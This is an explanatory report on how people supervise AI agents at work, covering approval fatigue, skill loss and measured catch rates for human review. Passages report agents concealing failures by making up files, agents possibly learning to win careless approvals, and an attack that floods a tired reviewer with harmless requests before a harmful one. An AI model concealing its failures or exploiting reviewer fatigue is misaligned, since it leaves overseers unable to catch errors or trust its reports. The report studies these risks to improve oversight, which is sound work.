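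Some users turned the requests off altogether. A quarter of sessions with a user present started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. The share of users who work this way could be smaller. If one user in ten always bypassed the checks and ran three times as many sessions as each of the others, that user would account for 25% of all sessions. At some point, 62% of users had either used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. This figure combines two very different choices, because one click may stop only a single kind of request, while the bypass mode stops nearly all of them.

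These figures all describe programmers, and they come from an article in which Anthropic argues for replacing manual approval with its automated check. But they show what people did with their settings, which is better evidence than what people say about their habits.

A standing permission can outlast the reasons for it. Claude Code's auto mode suspends the broadest permission rules so that an automated check can examine the commands they would otherwise allow, but the rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode. Someone who returns to manual approval for a delicate job may therefore find that the agent runs Python scripts without asking. Office permissions can also remain in force after a supervisor leaves or the company replaces the model. The company could give each standing permission an owner, an expiry date and a note of how many checked cases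 support it, and review it whenever someone widens its scope.

### The shortcuts developers use

Usage data can't show why people check less. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). All used software agents at work at least weekly, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did.

The developers did much of their supervision before the agent started, by writing standing instructions, blocking certain actions, agreeing on a plan and dividing the work into small pieces. They rarely watched the agent as it worked, perhaps because small tasks finish quickly. They did most of their checking afterwards, and the researchers identified four shortcuts in how they did it.

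Some developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what the agent would do. They had often helped write the plan, and it was far shorter than the resulting code, so checking the plan instead of the code saved a lot of time. But an agent can depart from its plan. One developer said that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent would start doing things he hadn't asked for. Relying on the plan may therefore become less safe as people give agents longer tasks.

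Other developers took passed tests as proof that the code was correct. When an agent fixes one fault, it may change something elsewhere, so a developer who checks by reading has to read everything again, while one who relies on tests can just rerun them. Several developers acknowledged that this works only if the tests are good. The help desk agent's check that the saleswoman's account is active is a poor test, because it passes no matter who sent the email.

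A third shortcut was to skim the names of new functions, the agent's summary of its changes, or a diagram it had drawn of the finished program. Skimming can quickly reveal a missing piece, but it is less useful for catching a mistake that the agent has repeated in its summary.

Developers also trusted the agent more in areas they didn't know. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had read every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is useful evidence if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but two help desk agents that read the same outdated refund policy will probably agree on the wrong amount.

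The two researchers who analysed the interviews at first disagreed about whether these habits were risky shortcuts or ways of coping. They eventually agreed to call them imperfect but necessary, since nobody can follow everything a fast agent does. In the short run, the habits make sense for the person using them, because the time saved is immediate and certain, while an error may appear months later and be left for a colleague to fix. A developer who keeps taking the shortcuts may also come to know the code less well and find later errors harder to spot.

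Several developers checked the agent's work more closely when the stakes were higher, as justified reliance requires. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. The study relied on people's accounts of their own work, so it can't show how often the shortcuts let errors through. It also mainly covered well-funded technology companies and small tasks.

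### What developers report in surveys

Surveys suggest more caution than the settings data do. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a late-April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals. The share who use agents at work had risen to 59%, from 31% a year earlier. Yet 63% rarely or never let agents finish tasks without human intervention, and 60% block them from making unapproved system changes.

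The survey reported in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) covered individuals in 177 countries, so it supports a claim about most respondents. Salivio presented the results as showing that most organisations limit their agents' autonomy, but the survey doesn't show what employers' policies are, and several respondents could work for the same employer.

The survey and Anthropic's data can both be accurate. A programmer who bypasses permission checks but interrupts the agent twice an hour can truthfully say that it rarely finishes a task without intervention. One who has allowed the agent to run all Python scripts may regard everything those scripts change as approved. Heavy users also count for more in session data than in a survey, where each person answers once. People may also overstate how carefully they check. According to the copy of the survey on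 traeai, the strictest answer available was that the respondent never lets agents work alone and reviews all output before an agent changes or opens any file. Few people could keep that up with an agent that opens dozens of files in a session.

In another survey, by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, 96% of developers said they don't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always check it before adding it to a project. Many may be relying on code they don't trust, but the gap between the two figures would also include developers who mostly trust the code and skip the check only on throwaway scripts.

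### How far this applies to office staff

None of these studies follows support, finance or HR staff as they supervise an office agent. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that little research examines how people oversee AI in real workplaces. In Anthropic's February sample, nearly half of the agents' actions were in software engineering, while customer service and finance each made up no more than a few per cent.

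Anthropic expects that trust may grow more slowly in fields such as law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's work is harder than running a program to see whether it works. But reliance could also grow faster in such work than it does among programmers, who notice some mistakes because the software crashes. If the supervisor can't easily tell a wrong refund from a right one, and customers who receive too much keep quiet, the agent will seem to have a perfect record.

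Scheduled work is the last stage of the process and the least studied. Anthropic's session figures cover only Claude Code sessions with a user present, and its June study left out unattended use, even though such use makes up a substantial share of activity. The February sample gives a partial view because it covers single actions, which Claude rated from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Some common office jobs scored high for autonomy and low for risk. Watching an inbox and alerting staff to urgent messages, for example, averaged 7.5 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. If these ratings are roughly right, companies have left agents to do some low-risk jobs alone. The ratings don't show whether anyone reviewed the work later. Anthropic expects agents to take on riskier jobs with less supervision as they spread beyond software.

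## What supervisors stop noticing

The supervisor of an agent that works overnight has to find out afterwards what it did. Researchers have studied a similar problem in control rooms and cockpits for decades. They have looked at how much people know about work a machine does for them, and how well they cope when the machine makes a mistake.

### Perceiving, understanding and foreseeing

The researcher Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into perceiving, understanding and foreseeing. Suppose the help desk in our example has loosened its approvals over several months, and one morning the supervisor finds that the agent has closed 180 of the 200 tickets. She starts with the 20 open tickets because they need a decision.

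To see what happened, the supervisor has to know which accounts the agent unlocked, what it paid and which records it changed, but her screen shows a total of 180. Four of the accounts unlocked between 01:05 and 01:25 belong to people in the payroll department, but she would notice this in the log only if she sorted the entries by department or time.

The supervisor has to connect the four entries to understand what they mean. Each unlock followed the rules, but four payroll staff locked out within 20 minutes, in the middle of the night, suggests that somebody has been guessing their passwords. A clerk who unlocked all four accounts by hand might have become suspicious at the second or third. An agent that handles each ticket in a separate run can't compare it with earlier ones.

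To foresee the intruder's next move, the supervisor needs knowledge that isn't in the log. If she knows that salaries go out on Friday, she can expect the intruder to try changing employees' bank details before then and ask payroll to freeze such changes. A good handover report could list the four unlocks together and flag the pattern, but it is less likely to include the payroll calendar.

### Bainbridge's argument

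Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about industrial plants and aircraft, explains why people get worse at supervising automation as it improves. Designers who see people as unreliable try to remove them from the process, but they can automate only what they know how to automate. The people who remain have to watch the machine and do the tasks that were not automated, which tend to be the rare and difficult cases.

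Supervisors who stop doing the work lose the practice that prepared them to step in when it goes wrong. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched the machine may perform like a beginner when he takes over. Bainbridge thought that knowledge of the process would suffer too, because people learn it by using it and seeing what happens, and recall most easily what they use often. The operator also needs more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong when he takes over.

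Office work depends more on judgement than on physical skill. Suppose five people at a help desk used to share the 42 refund queries that arrived each weeknight, so each person decided about 42 a week. If an agent now escalates only two a night, each person decides two a week, both of which the agent couldn't handle. Someone who joins the team later may never see an ordinary refund query, and so can't easily tell when one looks odd.

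Watching the machine is no easier. Bainbridge cited experiments that found even highly motivated people can't pay attention to a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can signal a problem, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators write down readings to stay alert, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

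Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. For example, an office agent that lost access to the current refund policy could use a copy from an old email instead. Every closing note would look normal, and the agent would close tickets as usual until the policy changed.

Bainbridge also noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand often came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly takes over from a machine has to decide with much less information. The help desk supervisor is in a similar position if she starts approving refunds at one minute past eight. For these reasons, Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

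The argument in her paper is based on other people's studies, and some of it applies only partly to offices. A plant operator may have seconds or minutes to respond. A help desk supervisor can usually look up the policy or ask a colleague, so slow recall does less damage. But the supervisor first has to suspect that a ticket needs a second look, and having time to look things up doesn't help with that.

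### Experiments on taking over from a machine

In an experiment Endsley and Esin Kiris published in 1995, participants did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies specialist knowledge to a problem. When the system failed, participants with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions. How much awareness they lost depended partly on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had gone from working things out to passively receiving results. A supervisor makes the same change when she stops calculating refunds and starts approving the amounts the agent calculates.

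Several more experiments of this kind followed. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 of these experiments. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which is higher when the machine does more of the work at one stage or takes on later stages, such as choosing and carrying out an action. "Lumberjack" refers to the saying that taller trees fall harder.

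Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects. The meta-analysis therefore ranked the conditions within each experiment by automation and by performance, and measured how closely the two rankings matched. A result of +1 means performance was always better with more automation, and −1 means it was always worse.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average rank correlation with more automation |
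|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to improve performance while it worked and worsen it when it failed. The trade-off was steeper in experiments that compared software that only analyses information with software that also chooses the action. In those experiments, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a failure, although the second figure comes from only two experiments. An office agent that closes tickets on its own is the riskier kind, because it chooses the action.

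These figures don't show how much worse people became, so a company can't use them to predict how many errors its supervisor will miss. The experiments also produced conflicting results. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* tested 30 people in simulated trials with several automation failures. According to the meta-analysis's scoring, situation awareness rose with automation, and performance after a failure hardly changed.

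### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study control rooms, doubted that these results hold for experienced people doing complicated work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they noted that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone other than students. Those four, which involved military staff, air traffic controllers and airline pilots, showed no consistent trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the trade-off may exist for simple work that a student can learn in a few hours.

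Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported their own test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed nuclear crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator, with software that automated the procedures to different degrees. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, but the researchers found no effect on workload or on how well the crews dealt with failures.

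*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) also describes a related experiment in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient without measurably worsening performance when something failed. Its participants worked alone, and most were engineers without an operator's licence.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the test with licensed crews had left out the most important failure, that of the procedure software itself. The fault in the test was a plant valve that didn't close, and software that helps people deal with plant faults could well improve their response to one. They also objected to measuring awareness by asking operators how important various readings were, because an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.

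The experiment had eight crews in each condition, so it might also have missed a real difference. The operators' own ratings of how far "out of the loop" they had been did fit the trade-off. In their slides, Jamieson and Skraaning defend the awareness measure by noting that it had picked up differences in another experiment at the same laboratory. Wickens and colleagues consider the question open.

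In an office, the kind of failure makes a big difference. If the company's payment provider goes down overnight and the agent reports this correctly, the supervisor is in much the same position as the nuclear crews, and more automation may help her. If the agent misreads the refund policy and reports 42 decisions as correct, she faces a kind of failure that the crews never faced.

Office staff also fall between the two groups of participants. An accountant with 20 years' experience has little in common with a student who learned a task that morning, but probably hasn't rehearsed emergencies in a simulator. A company that wants to know how its own staff would cope should therefore test them on mistakes that the agent itself makes and reports as successes.

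### What 36 people noticed in a coding agent's work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind with a coding agent. They first interviewed 12 students and professionals who regularly used AI. The interviewees said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or after a run of good results. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

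Some supervisors deliberately stopped paying close attention. Others realised they had stopped only when something went visibly wrong, such as an AI citing an article that didn't exist. Several described staying busy without thinking about the work, for example by repeatedly telling the agent to fix whatever had just failed.

The experiment had 36 participants aged 19 to 35, all with at least basic knowledge of Python programming. Each completed six short tasks with the agent, such as adding up members' charges or merging class timetables. The agent's first version was correct in two tasks. In another two it contained a fault but still passed the automatic tests. In the remaining two it failed the tests, and a comment pointed out the problem. The code had to pass before participants could move on, but the instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functions.

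Supervisors readily noticed the visible failures, but they fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with a usable result (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished work at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the fault, so asking a supervisor whether she is sure would reveal very little about whether she had fixed it.

Nearly all of them did some checking of their own. The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

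| Stage reached | Attempts out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two faults by reading and editing the code. The largest loss came between the first two stages, where people reran the example supplied with the task or asked the agent in general terms to check its work. In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but testing one charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

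A help desk supervisor who only rereads closing notes can miss a wrong refund. To catch it, she has to compare the payment with the order and the policy.

The catch rate depended heavily on the fault. Participants fixed 75% of the billing faults, but only 8% of those in a task where the agent merged back-to-back classes. A different set of faults could therefore have produced an overall rate very different from the 39% for these six.

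Supervisors who were more skilled at the underlying work fixed more of the silent faults. Beginners in Python fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A company choosing someone to supervise refunds should probably value experience in deciding refunds over experience with agents.

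The fix rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen how their first solutions did. They checked about as often as before, but tended to look in better places and were more likely to recognise a fault when they had the evidence. One participant explained that they had begun to suspect a trap.

Few supervisors receive a list of the errors they missed, so the first round may be closer to ordinary office conditions. That round had only 36 attempts, so the true rate for such people and tasks could be anywhere from about 16% to 44%. A real supervisor might do better because more is at stake, and one participant said they would have checked a serious task more carefully. But the supervisor has 180 pieces of work to examine, while the participants were given one at a time.

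People may also pay closer attention only briefly after seeing the agent fail. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and overall the participants caught silent faults about as often before a visible failure as after one. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds in offices, seeing an obvious mistake won't make a supervisor more careful a few days later.

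Inattention may be hard to detect from a supervisor's behaviour. The participants wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded their heart rate, but neither measure reliably distinguished the faults they fixed from the ones they missed. Keystroke rates and mouse movements didn't help either. Attempts that ended in a fix took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes for the others, and included a larger share of time without typing. But correcting a fault takes time, so the longer attempts don't prove that slower checking catches more.

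### The argument that overseeing degrades the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents wears down, over time, the abilities that supervision requires. Their position paper draws on other people's research and reports no experiment of its own.

In their account, people who delegate their work have fewer chances to look for evidence, compare views and build up knowledge. Their skills fade, and newcomers may never develop any. Supervisors also take shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation, and approval fatigue makes it hard to stay alert for the rare request that needs careful thought.

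Mitchell and colleagues then describe how the agent could make this worse. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and companies often judge agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove. If a tired supervisor approves a plan because it reads well, the approval may count as a success. Even if nobody intended it, training on many such approvals would favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are easy to approve without much thought. Supervisors would then check even less, making their approvals less informative.

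They describe this loop as potential and don't report having observed it. It also requires the supplier to train on a company's approvals, and whether that happens depends on the product and the contract.

A company could create a small version of the loop without training anything, by choosing agents based on their approval rates. Suppose the invented help desk compares two versions of its agent on 100 refunds, and each version gets four wrong. The first version flags uncertainty, so reviewers stop three of the errors and approve 97 refunds. The second always sounds certain, so reviewers stop one error and approve 99. A company that prefers the higher approval rate picks the second version, which lets through three errors instead of one.

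Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an agent might learn which failures its supervisor is likely to miss. They cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by making up files. Such concealment is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a handover report, but it doesn't show that the agents had learned what a particular supervisor overlooks.

The links in the overall argument have very different support.

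| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| People miss plausible errors and still feel sure of the result | Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment | Measured, in short programming tasks |
| More automation makes it harder to take over after a failure | The meta-analysis, disputed by Jamieson and Skraaning | Measured in laboratories; unsettled for experts |
| Using AI a lot weakens critical thinking | Studies and self-reports that Mitchell and colleagues cite | Partly measured, often for people using AI to do a task, not to supervise an agent |
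| Months of supervising an agent make a person worse at it | Inference from the claims above | Conjecture |
| Careless approvals train agents to win more careless approvals | A series of plausible steps | Conjecture |

One of the studies behind the third claim found reduced brain connectivity in people who were using a language model to write essays. This may have been because they were doing less of the work, so it doesn't show that they had become less able to write an essay by themselves.

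One of three objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks its user to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are changing faster than researchers can study their effects. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who had used agents a lot were no better at catching faults, which suggests that practice alone isn't enough. But participants improved within one session after they saw their results, so people may adapt if somebody tells them what they missed.

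Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but argue that an explanation helps only a person who examines it, and can increase trust in a wrong answer. An interface also can't fix exhaustion or give a supervisor knowledge she doesn't have. Still, in 36 of the experiment's 71 attempts, the participant never produced evidence that exposed the fault, while participants had the evidence and failed to recognise it in only five. A tool that points out untested requirements could therefore help a lot.

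Some people also expect that better-aligned agents, which more reliably do what their users want, will need less watching. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet demonstrated the progress this would require, and that current rules require human oversight anyway. They also argue that training on users' preferences isn't a reliable fix, because people tend to prefer agreeable and confident answers even when such answers make them less careful.

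That reply leaves out the possibility that agents improve faster than supervisors decline. Suppose an agent's error rate falls from 3% to 0.3%, while the share of errors its supervisor catches falls from 50% to 20%. Uncaught errors per 1,000 cases then drop from 15 to 2.4, so customers are better off even though the supervisor has become much worse at the job. The company would be worse off only if the remaining errors were far more expensive, which is possible if they are the strange cases that Bainbridge worried about. Mitchell and colleagues give good reasons to expect weaker oversight, but a company also has to count the errors that get through and what they cost.

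### Skill loss in office work

Supervisors can lose track of an agent's work, and they can also lose the skill to judge it. A supervisor who doesn't know what happened overnight can read the log, but that won't help much if she has forgotten how to assess a refund.

These studies offer little evidence on skill loss in offices. The experiments compared levels of automation or kinds of fault, so they can't show how quickly a skill fades over months. Bainbridge gives no timescale. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on "deskilling" from extended use of AI, but don't estimate how long it takes in office work. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said their coding skills were getting rusty because AI now generated everything, but this is a single person's impression and concerns programming.

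A company can estimate how much skill it will lose through staff turnover without knowing how fast people forget. Bainbridge noted a concern that the operators of her day were relying on skills they had learned by hand, which later operators wouldn't have. If a fifth of the invented help desk's staff leave each year, only about half of the original team will remain after three years (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The replacements for those who left may never have handled ordinary refunds, even if the remaining staff have forgotten nothing.

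A supervisor's knowledge can also go out of date. Someone who decides 42 refunds a week will probably come across a policy change within days, while someone who decides two a week may apply the old rule for a month before a case reveals the mistake.

To find out whether its staff are losing skill, the company would have to test them without the agent before it hands over the work, and again some months later. If the team made four errors in 100 decisions at the start and ten in 100 a year later, the difference could well be due to chance. Detecting a change of that size reliably would take nearly 300 decisions in each test. For a team of five, that is about 60 cases per person in each test, or two hours' work at two minutes a case. The two sets of cases should be equally difficult, and the company should test new staff separately, since they may never have had the skill.

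## How often human approval catches a mistake

A supervisor who has kept her skills still has to use them when the agent asks for approval. The protection that approval gives depends on the catch rate, which is the share of harmful actions a reviewer stops out of those that reach the reviewer. In the studies below, the catch rate ranges from about 5% for people who had already answered dozens of requests to about 41% for managers whose whole task was to look for errors.

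### One dangerous command among routine requests

The largest test of approval requests comes from Anthropic, which published it in August 2026 to support making auto mode the default. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful ran if the tester approved it, because only the text on the screen had changed.

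The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. With this many testers, the margin of error on their rate is only about two percentage points either way, so any serious doubt about the figure has to be about how the test was set up.

Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers stopped six that auto mode allowed. The other two numbers come from subtraction.

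| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have been a weak backup for auto mode. Adding their refusals would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. They caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of the 116 that it missed, so the commands that got past auto mode were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

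The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but some of it could have another cause. The article doesn't report how many testers were in each group or whether the timing of the dangerous command was randomized. Testers who click through requests quickly are more likely to reach 50, and they may have been careless from the start.

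The study's setting limits how far its results apply to offices. The testers had no projects or data of their own at stake, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The article doesn't report how well they understood such commands. It also doesn't report how many harmless requests they refused, which matters because someone who refused everything would have scored 100%. The comparison was run by the company that sells auto mode.

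An office agent's request to pay a customer $80 is easier to read than a coding agent's command to delete files, but the reviewer can't tell from reading it whether the company owes the money.

### Approval rates in ordinary use

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic accepts that most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that a rate this high suggests many users approve requests without reading them.

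The approval rate alone can't show whether users approve requests carelessly. If one request in 100 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99%, more than the users' 97%. A reviewer who refuses 3% of requests at random also approves 97%, but catches only about 3% of the harmful ones. The test with planted commands is better evidence of careless approval because the researchers knew which requests the testers should have refused.

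Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They evidently push back on some kinds of request, but this figure isn't a catch rate, because someone may reject a plan when they just prefer a different approach. For the same reason, a help desk can't learn its supervisor's catch rate by counting the approvals in its log.

### Managers looking for errors in documents

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested people whose job includes checking other people's work. They surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources (HR) and finance, 857 of whom also took part in an experiment. The experiment ran from 7 to 30 January 2026, according to its registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026). Each participant had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. HR managers received job descriptions, and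 finance managers received budget documents. The analysis covers the 813 participants who passed an attention check.

Managers who believed that an AI tool had drafted the documents found about 41% of the errors, and about 30% of the passages they flagged contained no error. These rates exclude managers who didn't submit a review, about 100 across the whole experiment. The 41% is still much higher than the testers' 13.6%, and it comes from office work. But the managers could give the documents their full attention, while the testers had to judge each request in the middle of another task.

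The experiment mainly tested whether managers review work differently depending on who they think did it. All groups received identical documents. One group read that an AI tool had produced them, another that they came from ALEX-3, an "AI employee" who reported to the managers, and a third that they came from Alex, a human employee. In their March 2026 draft, Wiles and colleagues found that these labels had no statistically significant average effect on how well managers reviewed the documents.

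The "AI employee" label did lower review performance among managers whose own companies list AI agents on organisation or workflow charts, who made up 23% of those surveyed. Their F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of errors found (the catch rate) and the share of flags that were correct, was 16% lower than with the "AI tool" label, falling from 0.44 to about 0.37. The catch rate fell from 37% to 30%, a relative drop of about 19%.

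Other accounts of the experiment give slightly different figures. According to HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, the July 2026 version still reports about 16%, and only for companies with agents on their charts. Head Topics' *「AI社員」が作った資料、人の書類よりチェックが甘くなる？*, a Japanese account of a version with a different subtitle, gives 17% for the same subgroup.

The Boston Consulting Group, where Wiles's co-authors work, gives 18% in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) and *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026), and mentions the subgroup in neither. The first also reports that managers assigned nine percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and eight points more to the AI. Both shifts match the draft's results for the subgroup, so the 18% very probably describes the subgroup too. None of these accounts explains the change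 from 16%, which could have come from a revised analysis or a switch from the F1 score to the number of errors found.

A difference of two points hardly matters, but leaving out the subgroup turns a finding about roughly a quarter of managers into one about all of them. Fortune (2026), for instance, wrote that putting agents on organisation charts was making human employees worse at their jobs. The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) correctly limited the finding to the subgroup.

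The finding is also uncertain within the subgroup. If its share stayed at 23%, the subgroup contained about 190 people, or a little over 60 for each label. The draft estimates that the label lowered the F1 score by 8.4 points more (on a scale of 100) in companies with agents on their charts than in other companies, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 16 points. Besides using different labels, the descriptions gave different histories. Finance managers read that they had only recently started using the AI tool, but that ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months. Some may have checked less because ALEX-3 seemed to have a track record, though the human Alex had also been there for six months and his label caused no such drop.

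The experiment also doesn't show that putting an agent on the org chart weakens checking, since the companies had chosen for themselves whether to do that. Wiles and colleagues looked for the same pattern by company size, industry and how often managers used AI, and didn't find it.

In the subgroup, about 72% of managers asked for a second reviewer when they believed that ALEX-3 had done the work, compared with 50% under the "AI tool" label, even though they lost tickets in the study's reward scheme for unnecessary requests. Wiles told HRD that these managers were "kicking it down the road". But they had also found fewer errors, so more of them had good reason to ask. If every second reviewer caught errors independently and at the same rate as the first, the total catch rate would be about 45% for the AI employee's work and 49% for the tool's. The second reviews would make up for about half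 of the loss but take more people's time.

Companies that call their agent a colleague could easily stop, and the evidence is good enough to justify doing so, though not to predict how many more errors a particular supervisor would catch.

### When a check pays

A check by a person is worth its cost if

catch rate × error rate × cost of an error > cost of the check.

The earlier calculations for the invented help desk assumed that a reviewer catches half of the wrong refunds. The measured rates give a less favourable result. The table uses the same 3% agent error rate, $80 average overpayment and $1 cost for a two-minute check.

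| Catch rate | Where the rate comes from | Loss avoided per check | Average overpayment needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | The earlier assumption | $1.20 | $67 |
| 41% | Managers reviewing documents | $0.98 | $81 |
| 17% | Testers early in a session | $0.41 | $196 |
| 5% | Testers after 50 or more requests | $0.12 | $667 |

The company roughly breaks even on the check at the managers' rate and loses money at either of the testers' rates. If reviewers catch only 5% of the errors, the check gives the company almost no protection, so it should find a better check or leave large refunds to its staff rather than let the agent pay $600 refunds without approval.

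Even a very poor check can pass the test if it is cheap enough. A supervisor who glances at each refund for ten seconds costs the company about 8 cents per refund. If she catches 5% of the errors, she saves 12 cents per refund, which is more than the glance costs, but $2.28 of the original $2.40 expected loss remains. The test only shows whether a check is better than none, so the company still has to decide whether it can accept the remaining loss.

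Resets of administrators' passwords have the same problem, with more money at stake. The expected loss was up to $20 per reset, so a $1 check breaks even at a catch rate of 5%. At 17%, the check is worthwhile because it saves $3.40, but the company still faces an expected loss of $16.60.

Checks also delay customers, and reviewers wrongly refuse some harmless actions. The managers' false flags suggest that these refusals can create considerable extra work, because somebody has to look at each flagged passage again.

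An average catch rate can also make a check look better than it is. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study based on described scenarios, users expected more severe failures to be harder to notice. If those expectations are right, reviewers mostly catch the less costly errors. Suppose $10 errors and $1,000 errors are equally common, and a reviewer stops half of the former and 5% of the latter. Multiplying her average catch rate (27.5%) by the average cost ($505) gives a saving of $139 per error, but she actually saves $27.50. The company should therefore apply the rule to each kind of error separately and add up the results.

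The reviewer may also apply a version of the rule to her own time. *Delegation and Verification under AI* models a worker who weighs the time and effort of checking against her own benefit from it, which can differ from her employer's. A wrong refund costs the help desk $80, but the reviewer may lose nothing if nobody traces it to her. In the model, some workers rationally check less than their employer would want, even though they are neither lazy nor biased.

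The model also predicts that tiny differences in skill can lead to very different behaviour. With the refund figures, the break-even catch rate was about 42%, so somebody who catches 43% of the errors should check every refund and somebody who catches 41% should check none.

### How asking more often can let more harm through

The rule treats the catch rate as fixed, but the rate may fall as the number of approval requests rises. Turan (2026) simulated this for coding agents in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. A program scores the risk of each proposed action from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a person.

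Asking a human to approve every action would be the safest policy if the reviewer never made a mistake. In the simulation, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of requests, called the capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 has a 50% chance of catching a dangerous action at the fiftieth request and a 20% chance from the sixty-fifth onwards.

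Lowering the threshold for review means that fewer dangerous actions run unreviewed, but the reviewer also gets more harmless requests and is more tired when a dangerous one arrives. Beyond some point, the harm from fatigue outweighs the benefit of reviewing more actions. Turan simulated this with 125 actions, many of them chosen to be hard to judge.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when everything goes to review |
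|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by sending many harmless requests before a harmful one. With a capacity of 25 and a policy that sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When the policy sent only 26% of routine actions, the attack began to succeed only after about 100 harmless actions. A help desk that accepts email from strangers is exposed to this attack because anyone can send it 50 ordinary tickets.

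The simulation involved no human reviewers. Turan assumed the shape of the decline, so the simulation shows that more requests would make oversight worse if people tire in this way, but not whether they do. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, even after a break. Two-thirds of the actions should have gone to a person or been blocked, far more than an office agent would normally propose. Anthropic's results support the direction of the decline, but its testers caught only about 17% at the start, while the simulated reviewer starts by catching everything.

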